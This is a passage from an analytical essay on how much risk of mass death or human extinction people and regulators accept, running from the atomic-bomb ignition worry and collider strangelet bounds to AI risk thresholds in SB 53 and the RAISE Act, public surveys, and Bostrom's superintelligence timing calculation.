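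Others doubted the shelters. Shuttleworth, in *Closed System*, a hostile review of the 1962 book, agreed that civil defence could reduce deaths, but added that a war would kill very few people if everyone first moved to the moon. In 1961 a Harvard Crimson reviewer predicted that anyone who finished *On Thermonuclear War* would probably become angry, in a direction that depended almost entirely on their existing views.

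Kahn's nonchalant talk of casualties in the tens of millions also upset the American public, according to Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*. Flanagan's refusal fits the taboo account well, but much of the other criticism was about whether Kahn's plans would work and what they might encourage. Nobody ran an experiment to find out which of these objections bothered ordinary readers.

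### The odds that Compton accepted

Scientists building the first atomic bomb had already considered whether it might kill everyone on Earth. By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried about what Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* calls a "terrible possibility." A fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, gets hot enough to make light atoms fuse, and fusion releases more energy. If each fusion set off others, one bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a physicist who ran another of the project's laboratories. Theorists who studied it found that the burning material would lose heat faster than it produced heat, so the fire would go out.

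In 1959 Compton discussed the episode with the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about it in The American Weekly. According to Nautilus, he told her it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind." By her account, he had also set an acceptable level of risk and approved the test because the calculated odds were slightly below it.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives the figure as three in a million, but Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the first figure implies about 6,900 expected deaths and the second about 770.

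It is also doubtful that anyone calculated such odds. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, went back to the Los Alamos report on the problem and found no basis for a probability. The report's three writers called an unlimited chain reaction unreasonable to expect, but conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large."

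Compton may not have told Buck the odds. In a later article, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Horgan writes only that Compton "allegedly" did. Kent thinks Buck's account is probably accurate because Compton never corrected it, although he died three years after it appeared.

If Compton did say both things, he professed an absolute rule and then allowed an exception if the chance was small enough, as Baron and Leshner's participants did with genetically engineered wheat. Compton's exception covered everyone on Earth, including people in neutral countries, and none of them knew about it. Even so, Kent found no sign of controversy after the 1959 article, perhaps because any danger had passed fourteen years earlier.

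### Bounds on destroying the Earth

In 1999 people objected to an experiment that Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start with its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. That July The Sunday Times ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth."

The scenario that physicists examined most closely involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had turned the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a list by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson of the unlikely conditions this would require: strangelets would have to exist, be reasonably stable, and carry a negative charge although theory strongly favours a positive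 one, and the collider would have to be able to make them.

Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence beyond theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, one would probably have destroyed the Moon by now. A group working for Brookhaven calculated the largest chance of disaster consistent with the Moon's survival. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, did the same with the rate at which stars explode. The results depended on each group's assumptions about how strangelets form and move.

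The table shows the upper limits for RHIC's planned ten-year run, with the number of deaths each would imply for a world of six billion people.

| Evidence | Chance of disaster is below | Expected deaths are below |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
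| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The third column uses Kent's method, which multiplies the chance by the number of people who would die. For the CERN group's main result, six billion divided by 50 million is 120 expected deaths.

Kent asked whether the government would have allowed RHIC to run if it were certain to kill 120 people. He was sure it would not, and guessed that most people would put the limit at about ten deaths or fewer. He then argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. People generally pay to avoid large gambles, as when they buy insurance, and society presumably loses at least as much per person when everybody dies as when one person does. Someone who would refuse 120 certain deaths should therefore refuse a 1-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people, which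 also has an expected toll of 120.

Kent also found mistakes in the groups' reassurances. The Brookhaven group first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error." The CERN group wrote that its result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a 1-in-50-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. After Kent complained, the Brookhaven group removed its reassuring descriptions and declined to say what risk was acceptable. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

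Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He had a point, because 120 is an upper bound and the true number may well be zero. Kent acknowledges this and doesn't dispute the theoretical case that the collider was safe. But the CERN group had said its limit was reassuring enough without the theory, so it was reasonable for Kent to ask whether anyone would accept a risk as high as the limit.

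His own proposal is harder to defend. British rules on nuclear waste at the time aimed to keep the yearly risk below one in a million for events that would typically kill about five people. Scaled up to six billion people, the same standard allows a yearly chance of killing everyone of about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). A safety argument can hardly establish odds that low, because the chance that the physicists have made an error is much greater. Kent had already noted this difficulty in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the subject is a global catastrophe. He argued that more research before the experiment started could have lowered the limits on the risk considerably. He wanted society to agree in advance on an acceptable level of risk and to give the work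 to experts with no stake in the experiment.

Some of Kent's colleagues preferred to compare the collider with natural dangers. The chance that an asteroid ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth is about 1 in 100 million a year, and officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed whether an artificial risk well below that might be acceptable. Kent disagreed. He argued that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

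RHIC started in 2000 without causing a disaster. Before CERN opened a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2008, its safety group concluded that the collisions posed no danger, again citing the cosmic rays that have struck the Earth and the stars for billions of years. Two men sued in Hawaii to stop the collider, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

### Six hundred trillion dollars

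In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who had spent much of his career applying economics to law, put a dollar value on the collider's risk. He estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. According to *The Big One*, a long review by Parson (2007), Posner started with six billion deaths, doubled them to account for future people who would never live, and multiplied by $50,000 each.

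Posner knew this was a very low price. He accepted values of a statistical life of several million dollars for ordinary risks, but cut the figure about a hundredfold for chances of death smaller than one in a million, arguing that people tend to ignore such remote dangers. Parson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, found none of his reasons for the cut persuasive. Even at a constant value per life, people would pay a hundred times less to avoid a risk a hundred times smaller, so the fact that they pay less to avoid smaller risks is no reason to lower the value.

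The cut has the odd result that some smaller disasters cost more than extinction. Posner also considered a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, a quarter of humanity. Its yearly odds, about 1 in 250,000, were above his threshold, so he valued each life at $2 million and got a total of $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction. According to Reason, an attack with an engineered disease that killed 100 million Americans would also cost more than extinction, at $1 quadrillion.

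Posner's verdict on RHIC was equally sensitive to its assumptions. He put the benefits at $250 million a year, which left about $400 million over ten years after subtracting the cost of the machine. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year. Multiplied by $600 trillion, that is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade after discounting, which turns the gain into a loss of $100 million. Parson showed that with the CERN group's limit of 1 in 500 million a year, the risk costs only about $10 million over the decade and the collider is worth building. If the benefits are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider barely breaks even before counting any risk.

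How analysts count future people matters even more. Posner's doubling counted one lost future life for each person killed. Kent supposed that ten billion people might live on Earth at a time for another billion years, which makes the loss about ten million times greater than the deaths alone. Economists usually discount distant benefits, giving them less weight, but the results can be hard to accept. In a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a government minister noted that at a 5% yearly discount rate, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now.

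Few of Posner's reviewers seem to have thought him wicked for naming a price. The political scientist Graham Allison complained in The Washington Post of "heroic but arbitrary assumptions," according to Complete Review's *Catastrophe*. The philosopher Peter Singer called the reduced value for small risks "bizarre" but urged readers to take the book's warning seriously. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Thinking about the indeterminate*, thought the biggest weakness was that nobody knows how large the risks are, so nobody can know whether we are doing too little about them. The American Spectator's reviewer wrote in *Risky Business* that the ordinary model "crumbles" when the numbers are so speculative.

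The closest thing to a taboo reaction came from a libertarian critic at the Mises Institute, who said the value of such things could not be expressed in dollars and called the $600 trillion figure an unintentional "reductio ad absurdum." He also feared the new government powers Posner wanted. Posner used his price to argue for more protection, and people seem to have been less critical of the economists who did the same during the pandemic. These were professional reviewers, though, and a reader who found the book repellent might never have written about it.

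Hemel, a student journalist, described getting angry, partly in jest, in *The End of the World As We Know It*, a 2005 article for The Harvard Crimson. He took Posner's figure of 1 in 10 million to cover the whole decade, which gives 600 expected deaths. He wrote that he had lost sleep over them and had begun to gather fellow students for a protest at the laboratory. Then he asked Harvard's physicists, who told him that the risk was effectively zero, and he concluded that they were not guilty of endangering the Earth. His anger, so far as it was real, depended on the size of the risk. He also warned that the standard method would repel many readers because it gives a lower value to lives in poor countries.

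### Is human survival a sacred value?

Kent asked whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, and thought people had debated the question too little for anyone to know the general opinion. The philosopher Derek Parfit had raised it in 1984. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and one that kills everybody. He disagreed, because only a war that kills everybody destroys humanity's whole future.

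Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second means judging extinction uniquely bad.

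The researchers randomly gave some participants a different version. One was about zebras, and another made people sterile without killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers also gave the first and last versions to Oxford students and to people who considered preventing such risks the most important cause. The table shows the percentage in each group who judged extinction uniquely bad.

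| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44 | 35 | | |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47 | 29 | | |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50 | 39 | | |
| Promise of a very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect what would have come afterwards. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably grieve less for individual zebras and can attend to the species. The sterility version supports it in Britain, but in the United States the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers also suggest that more people would judge extinction uniquely bad if they thought more carefully, because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking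 were more likely to judge it that way. The reminder is weaker evidence for this, because participants were told which consideration to think about and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

If people held the survival of the species sacred, most should have judged its loss uniquely bad without any prompting. They seem to have cared about the people who would die, and a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would already kill most of them. Participants may still have held each of those lives sacred. Parson, who had studied these risks closely, sided with the majority and thought the important threshold was the end of advanced civilization, not the death of "the remaining hungry bands."

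Schubert and colleagues did not ask anyone to give something up for survival. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, by having people rank reducing extinction risk against other goals. Of 185 Americans asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another 251 Americans ranked it sixth on average among eight goals, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

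People ranked extinction low even though they thought it possible. The median American in both surveys put the chance within a hundred years at 5%. The median participant in the first survey said the chance would have to reach 30% before extinction deserved to come first. In another experiment, some participants first considered a threat to a city of one million people. The chance of extinction they required then fell from 20% to 9.5%, but their priorities stayed the same. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change other participants' priorities either.

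Many people therefore call human survival the top priority but rank it below schools and hospitals when they have to choose. Tetlock and his colleagues would call such a value pseudo-sacred. But Coleman and colleagues asked people to divide effort among good causes, as governments ordinarily do, and did not ask them to accept a risk of extinction in exchange for a benefit. People who would spend more on hospitals than on preventing extinction might still be furious with someone who proposed that trade.

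## How safe the public and regulators want AI to be

In 2025, University of Queensland researchers asked 933 Australians whether they would accept AI that would solve climate change and lengthen lives by 20 years but carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. Half said no. In the same survey, called SARA (Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence), 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which comes close to naming an acceptable-risk level. Regulators have set such levels for aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, but none appears to have set one for AI.

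### Where "4,000 times" comes from

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compared that wish with what forecasters expect. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, or one passenger in 30 million per flight. Noetel wrote that expert forecasters estimate the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher, and AI experts estimate it is 30,000 times higher. He likened the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

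Noetel's article doesn't show the calculation, but his figures allow a reconstruction. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, enough to fill about five Dreamliners a day. AI is not killing people at that rate, so the number must be a yearly average of possible future deaths. The article cites estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. These match the results of a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. People with strong forecasting records gave an AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance, and AI specialists gave it 12%. The two groups put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and 3% respectively.

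The table assumes a world of eight billion people, a smaller catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of them, and 75 years of risk.

| Step | Proven forecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30 million | 240 million |
| Chance of a smaller catastrophe | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from a smaller catastrophe | 14 million | 72 million |
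| All expected deaths, per year | 592,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 airline deaths | about 3,900 | about 28,000 |

Both results are close to the published ratios, so the researchers probably did something similar. If so, at least two thirds of the expected deaths come from the small chance that everybody dies.

### Whether the ratio compares like with like

The aviation figure counts people who died, while the AI figure multiplies subjective estimates of the chance of catastrophe by the world's population. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 2.13% chance thinks it about 98% likely that none will happen, whereas anyone living with five crashes a day would see people dying. Noetel also writes that Australians "currently" face this level of risk, although the estimates cover the rest of the century and most of the danger may lie in its later decades. Kent's reasoning about the collider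 at Brookhaven supports multiplying the chance of catastrophe by the population, but the image of daily crashes is misleading.

A bigger problem is that the ratio uses yearly totals, while airline safety is usually given per flight. The yearly total for airlines would double if people flew twice as much on equally safe planes. On the reconstructed figures, each person on Earth has an average risk of about 1 in 13,500 a year of dying from AI. This is about 2,200 times the risk to someone who takes one flight a year, but only 220 times the risk to someone who takes ten. Passengers have also chosen to fly, while an AI catastrophe would kill people who had never used the technology, which is a reason to ask for more safety from AI than from airlines.

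The number of airline deaths also varies. Learmount (2026), in *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance*, counted 420 deaths in 11 fatal accidents in 2025, which would cut the ratio from about 3,900 to 1,400. The rate of fatal accidents has fallen from one per 3.5 million flights a decade ago to one per 5.6 million over the past five years, according to industry figures reposted in InTravel Report's *IATA 2025 aviation safety report* (2026).

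None of these corrections closes the gap. For AI to cause no more than 150 expected deaths a year until 2100, the chance of extinction by then would have to be below about 1 in 700,000. That is roughly half the three in a million that Arthur Compton accepted for the atomic bomb in one version of the story. For the risk to be that low, the forecasters' estimates would have to be thousands of times too high.

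It is less clear that 94% of Australians meant to demand anything so strict. People who say that AI systems should be as safe as planes may be picturing a medical chatbot or a driverless car, and they give up nothing by saying so. One of the researchers behind an earlier Australian survey commented on the post *Australians are concerned about AI risks* that he did not know whether making the trade-offs more prominent would have changed the answers.

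Some questions in the 2025 survey did mention costs. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept a delay of 50 years. (AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).) But if a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, even a 0.5% risk means expected deaths more than 350 times the yearly deaths in aviation. Many people evidently want the aviation standard in general but support a much looser one when a question gives them figures, much as Baron and Leshner's participants did with engineered wheat.

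The half who turned down climate safety and longer lives look more like people with a protected value. Someone who counted only years of life for people now alive would take the offer, because 20 extra years for eight billion people comes to 160 billion years, while a 1% chance that everybody dies, losing 40 years each on average, is an expected loss of about 3 billion. But there are ordinary reasons to refuse, since extinction would also prevent later generations from being born, and a person may doubt that the promised benefits will arrive. Only 23% of the sample trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% feared too little regulation more than too much. The published results don't cover anger, so they cannot show whether people thought the offer itself was shameful.

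### Thresholds for risk and for capability

To act on such answers, a regulator would have to turn them into a rule. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish two kinds of rule for the most advanced, or frontier, systems. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may become. For instance, a regulator might prohibit models that raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards, whatever the odds of harm.

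Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a thousand people. Suppose also that analysts estimate that 100 people in the world would try such an attack, and that a model able to coach a beginner through the laboratory work would give each of them a 1-in-100,000 chance of success. The model would then add about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the limit. Safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would reduce the added risk to the limit. The regulator could then write the rule as a capability threshold, requiring safeguards at least that effective for any model that can coach a beginner.

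Koessler and her co-authors recommend this order, with the risk threshold helping to set the capability threshold and companies relying mainly on the capability threshold, because developers can test what a model does far more reliably than they can estimate how many people will misuse it. In the example, nobody really knows whether 100 people would try or 10,000. A limit on risk also gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates. But it ties the rule to something the public cares about, and a company that has written its limit down in advance will find it harder to justify a higher one later.

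### The airliner's one in a billion

People looking for an existing risk limit to apply to AI often turn to aviation. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The limits in the table come from Koessler and colleagues and from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation which argues that many people are too comfortable with extinction odds far above the limits that protect individual lives.

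| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US airliner | Failure that prevents a safe landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear plant | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| US rocket launch | Harm to the most endangered member of the public | 1 in a million per launch |

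The aviation number came from accident records. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs therefore had to keep serious accidents from system failures below one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could cause such an accident, and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each a rate of one per billion flight hours.

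The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, brought experts together at the 2025 AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some warned against comparing AI with industries such as nuclear power, because AI systems keep changing, have little history of accidents and serve so many purposes that their risks are hard to estimate. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

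Aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour permits far more expected deaths when it is applied to AI. If AI ran continuously from now to 2100 and had that probability of killing everyone each hour, the chance of extinction over the period would be about 1 in 1,500. That implies more than five million expected deaths, some 470 times as many as airlines would cause over the same period at 150 a year. A limit designed for planes carrying a few hundred people is very lax when everyone is at risk. An official who adopts "the aviation standard" for AI still has to choose between matching aviation's hourly probability and matching its expected deaths, and the two differ by a factor of hundreds.

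### Who gets to choose the number

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They ran the survey in the autumn of 2024.

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
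| Companies may play down risks to stay within the limit | 1.44 |
| Panels of many stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Limits from other industries may not suit AI | 0.82 |
| Limits from other industries should inform AI risk thresholds | 0.61 |
| A breach of a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

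The experts tended to favour borrowing limits from other industries, but they also tended to doubt that those limits fit AI. They agreed more strongly that AI companies should have a say (1.12) than that the public should (0.66), even though they worried about conflicts of interest. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questionnaire may have made thresholds look desirable.

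In practice, AI companies have been deciding how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on an Oxford meeting about sorting AI systems by expected harm into categories such as acceptable, dangerous and unacceptable. They value tiers partly because defining "unacceptable" forces people to decide how much risk they will take. They write that who makes this decision is a political question, and that without regulation it has fallen to developers. They also point out that each company assesses its own systems, although society bears the combined risk from all of them. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the European think tank CFG, reports that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and developers must show that they meet it.

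Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their 2025 safety frameworks around capability thresholds. OpenAI's, for example, aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not give an acceptable probability of that harm. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish such a framework and explain their thresholds, but it lets them choose what those thresholds are. Standard-setters have not set them either, since, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems.

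### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve something like help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

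Experts who rate AI risks also put deaths and dollar losses on the same scale. An Australian assessment, described in Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, defined "severe" as 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. The experts thought harm on that scale was at least 10% likely within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk if AI development continued as usual.

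Dividing the dollars by the deaths shows what price each pair would imply if its halves were equally bad.

| Text | People | Dollars | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Australian "severe" harm | 200 to 1,000 | 2 to 20 billion | 10 to 20 million |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 1 million | 100 billion | 100,000 |

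The last figure is half what Ford's staff allowed for a burn death in 1973, before any adjustment for inflation. The definitions were presumably not meant to price lives. Either the deaths or the financial damage is enough to meet them, the two laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, and nobody is offering to accept 50 deaths to save a billion dollars. Still, they put lives and money on one scale in a public document, and this seems not to have caused the kind of outrage Ford faced. The Australian price of $10 million to $20 million is close to what economists use, but anyone who objects to pricing lives should object to every row.

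California's stronger 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have allowed the state to sue developers over harms such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Technology companies fought it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but their objections concerned the burden on developers and which models it covered. The sums in these texts may have offended so few people because they are used to trigger protection, as sums were in the economists' case for distancing in 2020. The cut-off could look much worse in a law that shielded companies from liability, because the families of the first 49 victims would learn that their relatives' deaths fell below it. SB 53 avoids some of this problem by requiring developers to report even a single death or injury that results from losing control of a model.

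### A death caused by a robotaxi

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed about 500 people in China for a 2019 paper and found that respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan later traced such demands partly to people's belief that they drive better than average, since a car that was only safer than the average driver would seem to them less safe than their own driving.

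Americans drive about 83 million miles for each person killed on the road. A driverless fleet five times as safe would kill about one person every 420 million miles, and a successful company will eventually drive that far. At a conference run by the news site TechCrunch in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. "I think that society will," she answered, adding that companies had to be held to a high safety standard.

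Mawakana gave the only answer consistent with running such a service, since a standard of zero deaths would ban human drivers as well. She was describing a tragic trade-off, although the company earns money from every ride. In the same week, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for local voters to have a say over driverless cars. People were grieving for a victim with a name and a photograph, and the episode suggests that the tolerance people express in surveys may not last after the first identified victim.

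Robotaxi companies can count crashes and miles to check whether they meet a safety standard. But most of the expected deaths in the Australian comparison come from an event that could happen only once, so no developer could measure its rate this way.

### Opposing AI whatever its benefits

Some people would not be satisfied by any level of safety. To identify them, researchers use a question that comes from Baron and Spranca and has been used to study attitudes to genetically modified food. It asks whether a technology should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks." *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, reports a survey representative of Americans in gender, age and income. In that survey, 64% opposed genetic modification of food, and 71% of those opponents said it should be prohibited whatever the benefits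 and risks.

Victoria de Mello, Yoel Inbar and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They counted moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI ranked above genetically modified organisms and vaccines, with the sharpest rise just after the release of ChatGPT. Then they surveyed Americans about four uses of AI: art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. According to the abstract of an earlier version, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their view even if it proved beneficial. Another version reports the same resistance among opponents of AI art, companions and legal tools, but not chatbots.

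Taken literally, the answer meets the definition of a protected value, but Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment gives reason to doubt how firmly people hold such views. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein replied to the food study by Scott's team in *No Absolutism Here* (2016). They argued that it had found only "empty absolutism" in hypothetical answers, and that perceived harm explained 30 times more of the variation in absolutists' judgements than disgust did. Hicks (2016), in *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence*, objected that the researchers had conflated several kinds of moral rule that ethicists distinguish. Scott and her colleagues answered Gray and Schein that absolutists, as they had defined the term, refuse trade-offs and may also worry about harm.

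Participants may also not believe the premise. Someone convinced that AI art depends on stolen work cannot easily imagine a version with great benefits and minor risks, and may answer about the AI they know. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025), a later study by the food researchers, found that absolute opponents in the United States, France and Germany are also more likely to show other marks of a sacred value, such as indifference to quantity. Similar results for AI would strengthen the case considerably.

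The behavioural evidence is better than Gray and Schein's phrase suggests. The researchers brought participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which they could use AI. Those who scored one standard deviation higher in moralization used it 42% less. The difference is large, but people who never break a rule would not have used it at all, and a person who distrusts AI's accuracy might both condemn it and avoid it. According to a summary of the study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), opponents whose reasons are refuted one by one are feeling, not thinking. That goes too far, since people may hold a considered principle and still argue badly for it. Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, is more moderate. He says he wants moral views about AI to respond to evidence, but that rules which ignore consequences are needed too.

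Other research finds that people do weigh consequences. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Five perceived qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in the uses' average acceptability: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. This is more compatible with the findings of de Mello and her colleagues than it seems, because averages can follow risk and benefit closely even when a minority refuses to weigh them. People might also condemn dishonesty and unnaturalness without expecting any harm.

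Public opposition to AI comes closest to a taboo on trading lives when it concerns weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measured agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The researchers designed the questions to capture moral principle, and they note that the measure is poorly suited to finding people whose objection depends on results, such as how many civilians die. A person who agrees with the statement might be willing to let a human officer make the same decision with the same expected deaths. A one-in-a-billion limit on the machine's errors would not address that person's objection.

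## Calculations that AI is worth a risk of extinction

Half of the Australians surveyed in 2025 turned down a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life because the AI that provided them would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. By the simplest calculation in Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), 20 extra years would be worth a risk of human extinction of up to 33%, and the much longer lives he thinks possible would be worth a risk of up to 97%. Bostrom, a philosopher formerly at Oxford, helped persuade many people that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity, so the paper surprised his admirers and made some furious.

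### How a 97% risk can lengthen lives

Bostrom starts by comparing two choices, building superintelligence immediately or never building it. He assumes that if nobody builds it, the average person has 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If someone builds it and it works, he assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average.

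Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone as soon as it is launched. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x has to be below 33%.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching is worthwhile when

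x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The table applies this formula to several possible lifespans.

| Years left after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking, same quality of life | Highest risk worth taking, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 11% | 56% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 80 | 50% | 75% |
| 200 | 80% | 90% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

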